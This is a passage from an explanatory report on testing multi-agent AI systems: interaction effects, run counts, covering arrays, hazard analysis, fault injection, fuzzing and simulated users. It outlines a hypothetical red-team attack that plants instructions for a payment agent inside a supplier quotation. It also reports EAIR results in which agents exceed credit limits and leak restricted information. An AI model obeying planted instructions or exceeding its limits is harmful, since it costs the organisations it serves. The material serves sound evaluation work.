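A tester could also predict the combined rate by multiplying. Each factor alone makes bad orders 1.5 times as common, so the two together should give 2% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5%. The actual 12% is well above this too, so there is an interaction by either method.

Additive and multiplicative measures of interaction can give different results. Suppose the rate is 2% with neither factor, 6% with either factor alone, and 18% with both. The additive interaction is 8 percentage points (18 − 6 − 6 + 2). But each factor triples the rate and the two together multiply it by nine, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale. If the rate with both factors were 10% instead, the additive interaction would be zero, but a tester using the multiplicative scale would conclude that the factors partly cancel out.

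A company that wants to know how many bad orders to expect should use the additive scale, because a difference of 8 percentage points means 8 extra bad orders in every 100. Ratios are more useful for checking whether a factor has the same relative effect in a risky department as in a safe one. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the more striking answer.

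An interaction effect can also be negative because scores have a maximum. Suppose two improvements each raise an agent's success rate from 80% to 95%. Together they can't raise it past 100%, so the interaction effect I is at most 100 − 95 − 95 + 80 = −10 percentage points, even if the improvements don't interfere with each other.

### The cost in runs

Suppose a tester divides N runs equally among the four cells, and outcomes within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of A is its average effect across both versions of B. To measure it, the tester compares the N/2 runs with A to the N/2 runs without it, so the standard error is

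√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 runs:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

With the same runs, the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs.

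The derivation comes from Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Gelman also calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such a study does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If the two are equal, the tester needs 4 times as many runs to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect. If the interaction is twice as large, the tester needs no extra runs. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, also bases the required sample size on whether the second factor reverses, removes or weakens the first one's effect. In the purchasing example, sharing a memory adds 1 point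 with full records and 9 with summaries, so its main effect is the average, 5 points, and the interaction is the difference, 8 points. Detecting the interaction therefore takes about 1.6 times as many runs as detecting the main effect.

Detecting failures that need both conditions therefore takes relatively few runs, as long as the failures are common. If all four rates in the example were a tenth as high, the tester would need about 2,200 runs per cell instead of 200 to be equally sure.

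### Counting runs instead of agents

If ten agents take part in each run, 200 runs produce results from 2,000 agents. It is tempting to put 2,000 into the formula for the standard error, but agents in the same run make many of the same mistakes. By a standard rule for clustered data, m results that correlate with one another by r are worth only

m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent results. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. A tester who counted all ten would report a standard error less than half its true size. Sharing a memory probably also raises the correlation, so the error would be worst in the very cells that the test is about.

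A run counts as a separate result only if it starts fresh. When OpenAI's runs left messages for one another, a whole batch was closer to a single observation. Similarly, an approver who handles 40 runs is still only one approver, so the test needs several, assigned at random as in the trials with human participants.

### How much identical set-ups differ

Fresh runs of the same system can still turn out very differently. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, repeated its measurements in a second session. With the same configuration and model identifier, one kind of team averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. The two sessions gave similar results when the task determined who worked with whom, as in a chain. Richard and colleagues add that the variation in a model's single answers does not reliably predict the variation in a chain of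 steps, because each output becomes the next input.

If a tester runs the shared-memory cells on Monday and the others on Tuesday, a difference between the days will look like an effect of the memory. Running all four cells in random order within each session avoids this.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured this noise incidentally, while comparing two ways of telling an agent what had already failed. "Pull" put a summary of past failures in the agent's instructions, and "intercept" added a warning whenever the agent repeated a failed action. A third set-up shared nothing about past failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 customer-service tasks in each of the three set-ups and also played the customers.

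On the first attempt, there were no failures to share, so all three set-ups should have done equally well. The researchers checked that "intercept" and the set-up without sharing were making equivalent requests to the model. Yet the two had different outcomes on 32 of the 100 tasks, and one finished 10 points ahead. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the gap was zero. "Pull" beat "intercept" by 18 points in the original experiment, which was statistically significant even after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the repeat, "pull" lost by 3 points, and the researchers withdrew their explanation for its earlier lead.

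With both rounds combined, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two equivalent set-ups ran from −2 to 12 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then found that seven of the ten published gains they examined from coordination designs were below 12 points, so they claim that most such designs report effects smaller than the noise.

The claim needs some care. The ten results come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, and the researchers themselves call the comparison "not a verdict". On 30 airline tasks, they found almost no gap between equivalent set-ups. Nor is 12 points a fixed threshold. It reflects the number of tasks in their experiment, and a large enough study could establish a much smaller gain. Their own estimates of the tasks needed, starting from a 50% success rate, show how large:

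| Gain to detect | Tasks per set-up, different tasks | Tasks per set-up, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

The benchmark has only 114 tasks. Testing both set-ups on the same tasks reduces the work by about a third, because hard tasks then affect both equally.

Evaluators should therefore test a system against an identical copy of itself before testing it against a rival. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend a separate score for tasks where the agents had useful information to share, which in their case meant tasks where the first attempt had failed. Neither way of sharing failures helped on these tasks, but this is weak evidence because only 8 to 17 tasks per comparison had different outcomes. The purchasing company could similarly give a separate score to runs that began with something in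 the shared memory. It shouldn't select runs by whether the agents chose to read the memory, because the agents that did might have been the ones already in difficulty.

### A fair baseline for a group of agents

A comparison can mislead even with many runs if the two sides differ in more than the factor of interest. In the Anthropic experiment behind Anderson's remark about software vulnerabilities, for example, a group of 45 agents running Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a forum. They found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Agents working independently found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

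The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it also used about four times as many tokens. Per million tokens, the group found 9.9 flaws and the independent agents found 3.2, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. The independent agents were also told to search only the core directories of each project, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods to be roughly equal per token.

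A rough check supports this. Dividing half of the group's flaws by all of its tokens gives 4.9 per million. That is still more than 3.2, but the 3.2 is based on only 21 flaws. If flaws turn up independently, that count could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 32 by chance, or 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens.

Anthropic changed two factors at once, coordination and the freedom to choose where to search, so it has results for a group with both and a group with neither, but not for a group with only one. Counting only flaws in the core directories partly makes up for this. A full test would add independent agents that can search anywhere and coordinated agents that must stay in the core. It would also give every group the same token budget and, because the coordinated agents reviewed each other's findings, the same procedure for accepting a flaw.

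The two methods found partly different flaws. The large group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so only 12 appeared on both lists. A security team could reasonably use both methods, even if neither is more efficient.

### When the model and the framework interact

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three models, three frameworks and three benchmarks, which covered six kinds of task. The researchers kept the design of each agent system the same but let each framework use its own default instructions and error messages. On average, the best and worst models were 14.2 points apart, and the best and worst frameworks were 12.4 points apart. All three models were inexpensive and similar in ability, so a wider range would probably have made the choice of model matter more.

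Averages like these can hide an interaction. On a set of travel tasks, four of the scores were:

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex framework | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| smolagents framework | 59.8 | 90.4 |

If a developer starts with GPT-5-mini and LlamaIndex, changing only the model lowers the score by about 11 points, and so does changing only the framework. Changing both raises it by 19 points, so a developer who tried one change at a time would have kept the original system and missed the best one. The formula gives an interaction of 90.4 − 59.5 − 59.8 + 71.0 = 42.1 points.

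This is the largest of the 54 such comparisons that the published scores allow, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect. The scores also come without standard errors, and Emde and colleagues warn against reading much into individual rankings. But the agents' transcripts suggest that at least part of the interaction is real. The smolagents framework requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the user for clarification. After five questions, the user stopped answering and the agent received the message "max turns reached". GPT-5-mini misread this and rephrased its question up to 23 times. The other models didn't do this with smolagents, and GPT-5-mini didn't do it with the other frameworks.

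### Looking for structure in a running group

The methods described so far all require the tester to switch something on and off. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looks for signs of group-level structure in the record of what the agents did.

His agents play a guessing game in groups of ten. Each names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by settling into different roles.

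Riedl's main score is

S = (what the group's state now reveals about its next state) − (the sum of what each agent's guess now reveals about it)

The group's state is its error, or how far the total is from the target. "Reveals" refers to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A positive score means that the group's behaviour as a whole predicts its future better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions.

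For example, suppose two agents vote yes or no at random, the group's state is whether they disagree, and that state carries over to the next round. The current state gives one bit of information about the next state, but either agent's vote alone gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose the agents always vote alike and the group's state is their vote, which again carries over. Each vote alone reveals the next state completely, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The score is negative because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) acknowledges that a group of similar agents can therefore score below zero even if it has real group-level structure.

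Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions and compared the records with scrambled versions. After corrections for small samples, the typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions. This result holds only for the groups taken together, because just 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is fewer than chance alone would normally produce.

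A positive score also doesn't mean that the group does well. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made coordination more stable but didn't significantly change success rates. Riedl estimated how much information agents provided only jointly and how much they had in common. Neither measure predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better, which is itself an interaction effect. These results all come from a single game.

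Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call behaviour emergent only if the parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This would make such claims testable, but they accept that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, how far ahead to predict, or which of several incompatible measures of shared information to use. The purchasing company would learn more from the four-cell test, which measures overspending directly. Riedl's score is more useful when nobody can switch the factors, or when nobody yet knows which ones to switch.

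### Petrol prices in Germany

Sometimes the four combinations arise without a tester creating them. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and some stations bought it while their rivals did not. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

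In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had it. An earlier version of the study by Assad and colleagues covered only pairs of stations and found no change when one adopted and a 28% rise when both did. In the formula, that is 28 − 0 − 0 + 0, so the whole effect is interaction. A regulator who tested the software at one station while its competitor didn't use it would have found no rise in margins.

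The evidence is weaker than a randomised test would provide. The researchers didn't know which stations had the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. Stations that buy such software may also differ from those that don't. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station had adopted the software, assuming that head office's decisions have little to do with local conditions. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that the effects in the 2020 version were statistically significant only with this method.

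Two other findings support the view that the software weakened competition. Stations with no local rival gained nothing from it, although better demand forecasts should have helped them too. Where every station had adopted the software, each became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a price rise, which makes cutting prices less profitable.

It is also unknown whether the rivals used the same software. In simulations of two competing sellers, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found prices well above the competitive level only when both used one particular type of learning algorithm. Pairs with different algorithms stayed close to competitive prices. The effect may therefore depend on a rival having the same kind of software, and a test that recorded only whether each seller had any software would mix harmless pairs with harmful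 ones.

The total harm also depends on how often the conditions occur together. If one station in five adopted the software independently of its neighbours, both stations would have it in only one pair in 25. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did at first, but fewer did as they gained experience. The experiment provided only limited evidence that the algorithm kept prices high.

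## How do testers search for failures when there are too many combinations to try?

A four-cell test can determine whether two factors interact, but the purchasing company has many more than two and may not know which pair to suspect. Ten on/off choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and running each one 200 times would take more than 200,000 runs. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pair of choices in all four ways: both on, both off, and each on without the other.

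| Choice | Switched on in tests |
|---|---|
| Agents share a memory | 2, 3, 4 |
| Approver sees only a summary | 2, 3, 5 |
| Quoted prices exclude tax | 2, 3, 6 |
| The deadline is short | 2, 4, 5 |
| The supplier has little stock | 2, 4, 6 |
| A second department is also buying | 2, 5, 6 |
| Agents keep notes from earlier orders | 3, 4, 5 |
| The usual approver is away | 3, 4, 6 |
| The order needs two suppliers | 3, 5, 6 |
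| The payment agent can see the budget | 4, 5, 6 |

In test 1, all ten choices are off. Each choice is on in three of the other five tests, and no two choices are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five overlap, so every pair of choices is on together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each choice in a pair is also on in a test where the other is off. There are exactly ten ways to pick three tests out of five, so an eleventh choice would need a seventh test.

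Software engineers call this a covering array. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposed using covering arrays to test multi-agent systems, with a network of satellites as the example. They are attractive because the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of choices.

Running fewer tests this way assumes that most faults need only a few particular settings. Engineers have generally found that this holds for conventional software, but it is unproven for agents. The attack on Hugging Face may have needed at least four conditions: an unsolvable task, plenty of time, a shared service and disabled filters. The six tests above don't even cover every group of three settings. For instance, none combines a shared memory, a second department buying and an order that needs two suppliers.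 Covering all groups of three takes twelve tests.

Agents also behave differently from run to run. In the earlier invented figures, a shared memory and a summary-only screen together led to overspending in 12% of runs. Only tests 2 and 3 have both, so running the six tests once would have about a 23% chance of showing the problem. Running them twelve times raises the chance to 95% and still takes only 72 runs. But the other combinations overspend occasionally too, so a bad order in test 2 is only a reason to investigate further. As Lanus and colleagues warn, a covering array can detect a failure without identifying its cause. Test 2 has six choices switched on, and any of them could be involved.

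### Deciding what to vary

A covering array includes only the choices that somebody thought to list. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to make that list. One form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), STPA identifies unsafe interactions between parts, whereas older techniques such as fault tree analysis identify parts that fail. It therefore suits the €52,800 invoice failure, in which every agent did its job.

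The analysis has four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as paying more than the budget. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can instruct whom and what each controller learns in return. In the purchasing system, the approver controls the payment agent by approving or rejecting orders, and the one-line summary is the approver's feedback. In the third step, they ask how each instruction could cause a loss. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities, which the company could apply to the approver's decision:

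| The approval is... | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The approver is on holiday and a good offer lapses |
| Incorrect | The approver accepts a total that leaves out tax |
| Mistimed | The approval arrives after the quotation has expired |
| Out of sequence | The payment agent pays first and asks afterwards |
| Prolonged | An approval for one order also lets a repeat order through |
| Stopped early | An approval lapses when half the laptops have arrived |

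The fourth step is to work out how each of these failures could happen. For example, the approver might accept a total without tax because the summary dropped the words "excluding tax". Identifying a possible cause like this gives the testers something specific to vary.

STPA needs people who know the work. The clerk who used to telephone suppliers could have told the analysts about the tax check, which was missing from the agents' instructions. STPA also produces a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can help fill in the checklist, but they introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that does safety analysis, treating the on-call engineer as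 one of the controllers. One hazard it identified was that a report could be emailed while validation errors were still unresolved.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for each point where a person and a machine exchange information. In its invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller could ignore the AI in future, or follow it without understanding it. A confusing summary could have either effect on the approver.

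Drawing the system can reveal connections that a list of components leaves out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) introduces a notation for this called Agentology. It has different symbols for predictable software, unpredictable AI and people, and different lines for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through something shared. Two departments' purchasing assistants never exchange a message, but an Agentology diagram would still connect them through the budget ledger they share.

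A second type of diagram shows processes over time, with dashed arrows wherever a later process affects an earlier one. One arrow would run from the approvals back to the planning agent, which may learn to write summaries that get approved. Darius and colleagues associate purely self-reinforcing loops with unstable behaviour, so the testers would know to run this part of the system for weeks rather than an hour. They also say feedback is necessary for emergent behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

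Agentology and the method from Larwood and colleagues are proposals, illustrated with scenarios rather than tested against known failures. STPA is more established. All three produce a list of things that could go wrong, without estimating how often each would happen. The list will include the habit of splitting large orders only if somebody imagines an agent learning it.

### Planting faults at handoffs

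In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault to find out what it does. Software intercepts a message between two agents and damages it before the second agent receives it. For example, it could delete only the words "excluding tax" from the search agent's message. The testers then see whether any agent, or the approver, notices.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams on 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair. The researchers dropped, delayed or altered messages at three kinds of handoff: a request for work, an observation returned by a tool, and the evidence a worker agent passes on for the final decision.

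About a fifth of the failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Planted fault | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content of the evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

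A lost message tends to stop the work, so somebody notices, but a message with a piece missing, such as the tax note, still reads normally. A company that tested only for crashes and delays would be testing for the faults it was most likely to notice anyway.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three layouts. With faults present, a "flat" team completed 53.0% of its tasks, a team in a single chain 3.3%, and a team under a supervisor 3.2%. The flat layout was the chain plus a direct line that carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence to the final decision. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the handoff that this copy bypassed. At the other two kinds of handoff, the layouts differed by less than a percentage point. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second route for important information, not of flat teams in general. The company could provide such a route by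 sending the supplier's original quotation straight to the approver.

Even without a second route, agents sometimes recovered if they could look again. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, a tool's answer was lost before it reached the agents. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of those runs and succeeded in 74 of them. They failed in all 28 runs where they received no other table.

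Zhou and colleagues chose the faults, so their results don't show how often such faults happen in ordinary use. They could also count a run as failed when its answer was correct but the required evidence was missing. The worst fault varied with the task, so a company can't assume that a ranking of faults from another system applies to its own. With the flat layout, altered evidence led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software-repair runs, while missing evidence led to failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software-repair runs.

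Such tests are becoming easier to set up. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can plant a fault in one named handoff, such as from a planner to a coder, and marks the fault in the record of the run.

The testers still have to decide which faults to plant. They could start with the 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues (2025) list in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, based on annotated records of seven multi-agent frameworks. For each mode, the testers could either plant an example or write down why it can't occur in their system, which would expose gaps in their plan. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *EAIR* that the list classifies only tasks that failed. The purchasing agents completed their task when they paid the €52,800, so the testers also need to check the agents' actions against the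 company's rules.

### Changing things at random

Lists of faults to test for include only those that people expect. Fuzzing, an old software testing technique, can find others by feeding a program many randomly altered inputs and checking whether any make it fail. In a multi-agent system, fuzzing could change a number in one message, drop a sentence from another and swap the order of two more.

Fuzzing needs an automatic way to recognise failure, but random changes can make the expected answer wrong. If the fuzzer turns "40 laptops" into "400 laptops", the right order changes too. The company can instead check rules that hold whatever the messages contain, such as "never pay an invoice above the approved budget". Fuzzing will miss any failure that breaks none of these rules. It also wastes many runs, since most random changes are either harmless or obvious nonsense.

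In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by keeping the user's task fixed. Their tool changed which model an agent used, how random its output was and, where the design allowed it, the order in which agents spoke. It favoured the kinds of change that had led to new behaviour. One language model worked out from the program's code what the agents were supposed to do, and two others checked the records for behaviour that didn't match.

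Hui and colleagues report finding 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems in 16 open-source applications. Three older tools not designed for such systems found only a few crashes. In one application, four agents made short videos, and the last agent had to create the video and then end the session. The settings didn't allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the last agent could never finish. Each agent's instructions were reasonable, and the developers' one or two ordinary test cases would probably have missed the fault.

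The result is promising, but the applications were small, with 80 to 550 lines of code, and language models both defined correct behaviour and judged the failures. The result also supports fuzzing only a system's settings. Fuzzing the text of its messages has been tested less.

### Attacking the assembled system

Random changes rarely produce a persuasive lie, so testers also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, often by playing an attacker. The name comes from Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies mostly red-team the model, although the practice began as a way of questioning whole plans.

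A red team testing only the purchasing model might try to get it to write a fraudulent invoice. If the team is testing the whole system, it could set up a fake supplier whose quotation contains instructions for the payment agent, send the quotation on the last afternoon of the month, and phone the approver to say that the order is urgent. Each of these steps might fail without the others. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to start before anything is built, by asking whether the task needs AI at all and how people might come to rely on it too much.

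Their paper is a proposal, and the attack on the purchasing company is hypothetical. In the closest experiments from the earlier sections, researchers attacked with combinations of models or planted ideas in groups of agents, but no approver was present. A red team that includes staff in its attack needs the company's permission and a way to stop payments. Its results are hard to turn into a failure rate, because ten successful attacks may just reflect the team's skill or how much time it had. But each success shows that a failure is possible and gives the company a case to replay after it changes something.

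### When every agent stays within its limits

*EAIR* combines several of these methods. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, listed 13 ways in which agents in an organisation can each act reasonably and still break one of its rules. They then built small simulated workplaces for five of them and ran ten models in each, for a total of 1,158 runs:

| What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|
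| Several service agents gave a customer credits that together exceeded the limit | 47 of 60 runs |
| A reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier after a powerful vice-president had done so | 24 of 120 |
| An email to a customer misstated whether a discount had been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |
| Restricted information reached someone without permission to see it | 70 of 90 |
| A contract went to a reviewer who lacked the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

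The first row has the same problem as the purchasing company's shared budget. Each agent could approve small credits, but the limit applied to the total. When Ma and colleagues put the agents under more pressure to perform, they gave larger credits and checked the customer's history less often. In the fourth workplace, the agent holding the restricted information could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it didn't in any of the 90 runs.

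No model was safest in all five workplaces, so choosing a safer model wouldn't have been enough. The result in the second row also depended on who made the claim. The reviewer repeated the false claim blaming the supplier in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and 20% when it came from the vice-president. In a small follow-up, the speaker's power over the reviewer seemed to matter more than their title, but with 12 runs per condition the difference could have been due to chance.

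These workplaces are designed to give the failures a chance to occur, and the one with credits includes a customer who exploits the agents. Rates at a real company might be far lower. The study is better evidence that such failures are not limited to one model than of how often they happen.

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair what they found. One AI agent audited the records, another changed the workplace, and a third reviewed the change. The repairs were often simple, such as passing the requester's permissions along with the request. In 100 new runs, 20 for each risk, the original failure occurred only three times. That is a large improvement, but each repair was retested with only one model, and no failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The audits of the new runs also found 30 other problems, which a company could easily miss if it checked only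 for the failure it had just repaired.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

These methods all produce failed runs, and testers then have to work out why each one failed. The most direct way is to replay a recorded run with one thing changed. The company could restart the laptop order from just after the search agent's message, with "excluding tax" put back into that message, and see whether the order still goes over budget.

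One replay proves little because agents can act differently each time, so the testers need to repeat both versions. Suppose the order overspends in 18 of 20 replays with the original message and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one. The message then made the difference. But suppose they keep the original message, show the approver the full quotation, and the order overspends in 2 of 20. Either change prevents most of the overspends, so the testers can't single out one cause. And if two separate errors would each have pushed the order over budget, correcting only one won't prevent the overspend.

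Replay also needs a complete record, including the agents' memory and everything the supplier's website returned. Once a message changes, an agent may send the website a new request, and the recording won't include a response to it. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that records an agent's tool calls and alters chosen responses so that testers can compare the results. Its demonstrations involve single agents, and to test a team, the tool would also have to record and alter the messages between agents.

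Testers can use fewer resources by having a language model read the record of a run and identify which agent and step caused the failure. Researchers usually define the correct step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, as in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). They score the model separately on identifying the agent and the step. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run.

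Models are not yet good at identifying which agent or which step caused a failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model asked directly found the right agent in 53% of the records in one collection and the right step in 19%. In a second collection, the figures were 42% and 29%. Specialised methods do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports finding the step more accurately than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also gives credit for steps close to the right one, because an answer that is only slightly off can still help an engineer who will read the surrounding messages anyway.

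The auditor in *EAIR* flagged all 44 records with a known failure, but it also reported problems in 33 of the 56 records without one. Some of these may have been real problems that nobody had planted, but they all take time to check. Ma and colleagues made checking easier by requiring the auditor to cite specific steps in a fixed format. The citations led to real steps in 80 of its 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote freely. A diagnosis can still be wrong when the steps it cites are real, and a weak auditor still misses failures when it uses the format. Grok 4.20 flagged only 18 of the 44 known failures this way.

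It is harder to say how well people do, because benchmarks of this kind score models against labels in annotated records and treat those labels as correct, without testing the people who might assign them. The company could test both its engineers and a model by planting faults, since it would know which message it had damaged. It could give them the same failed runs and compare how often each found the right step and how long they took. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the scores would probably be too high, but the company could still use them to decide whether to ask an engineer or the model first.

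Correctly identifying the agent at fault may not show what to repair. By the usual definition, the search agent would probably be blamed for the €52,800 invoice because its message was the first to leave out the tax, but it had followed its instructions to return list prices. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to share the fault in one run, which fits this case better. The company might still change the approver's screen rather than any of the agents, if that is the easiest change that prevents the overspend in replays.

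## Can simulated users and simulated societies replace the real ones?

Testers can easily replay the laptop order 20 times with agents, but a human approver will remember the missing tax from the second replay onwards. A language model playing the approver can start afresh each time and judge 9,000 orders without getting tired. It also lets testers try a dishonest supplier or a furious employee without deceiving or upsetting anybody. Developers therefore often test with simulated users, and some researchers have filled simulated towns with agents. The results are useful only if the simulations behave enough like whatever they replace, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this.

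### How a simulated-user test works

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an early framework for testing whether agents stay safe while they talk to users and operate tools. The tester first writes a scenario. In one, smoke appears in the kitchen of a home that an AI agent manages, and the user wants to persuade the agent that there is no fire. The tester gives the simulated user a name, a background and a personality, and gives the agent a role and a set of tools. The agent doesn't know the user's goal, and the user can't see the agent's tools or what they return.

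During the conversation, another language model makes up the tools' responses, so the agent can call the fire brigade without placing a real call. Afterwards, an evaluating model reads the record with a checklist that neither side has seen. The checklist might include whether the house was damaged and whether the agent called the fire brigade unnecessarily. The evaluator gives a yes or no for each of five kinds of risk, and the episode counts as risky if any answer is yes.

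The researchers wrote 21 scenarios and had GPT-4o adapt another 111 from existing collections. With five user profiles per scenario, each of the 12 models had 660 episodes, for a total of 7,920, though the paper gives the total as 8,700. Between 49% and 71% of episodes were risky, depending on the model. Since the researchers chose dangerous situations and made some users malicious, these figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

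In scenarios adapted from one collection of known attacks, an agent running GPT-4-turbo showed up to three times as many risks over several turns as in a single exchange. With the newest of the three collections tested, longer conversations didn't raise the risk.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues also checked a sample of 100 simulated episodes. The simulated users were believable in 92% of them, and the made-up tool responses were free of critical errors in 94%. But believability is a weak test, because each simulated user can be believable even when the group as a whole is not. For example, a customer may be polite and have the order number ready, but a thousand real customers would not all be like that. The researchers warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

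### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

A better check is to give people and simulators the same tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that such comparisons were still scarce. Lu and colleagues (2025) compared simulated shoppers with records of real online shopping and found that the simulated shoppers took substantially different steps from the real ones.

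Two larger comparisons followed in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

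The transcripts suggest this is because simulated customers write differently from real ones. 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at the start, and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. This casts some doubt on HAICOSYSTEM's finding that well-meaning users help agents avoid risks by giving them information, because real users may give less information even when they mean just as well.

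To score the likeness, the researchers compared how often a behaviour occurs with the simulator (M) and with people (H):

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical rates score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Its short messages score about 7. The researchers averaged these scores for each of four kinds of behaviour, then combined the averages with measures of success rates and user ratings into one index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When they compared one group of people with another, the score was 92.7.

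The separate measures are more useful than the index:

| Who played the customer | Style (100 = same as people) | Reaction to errors (100 = same as people) | Average error in the agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 72.4 | 9.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 points |

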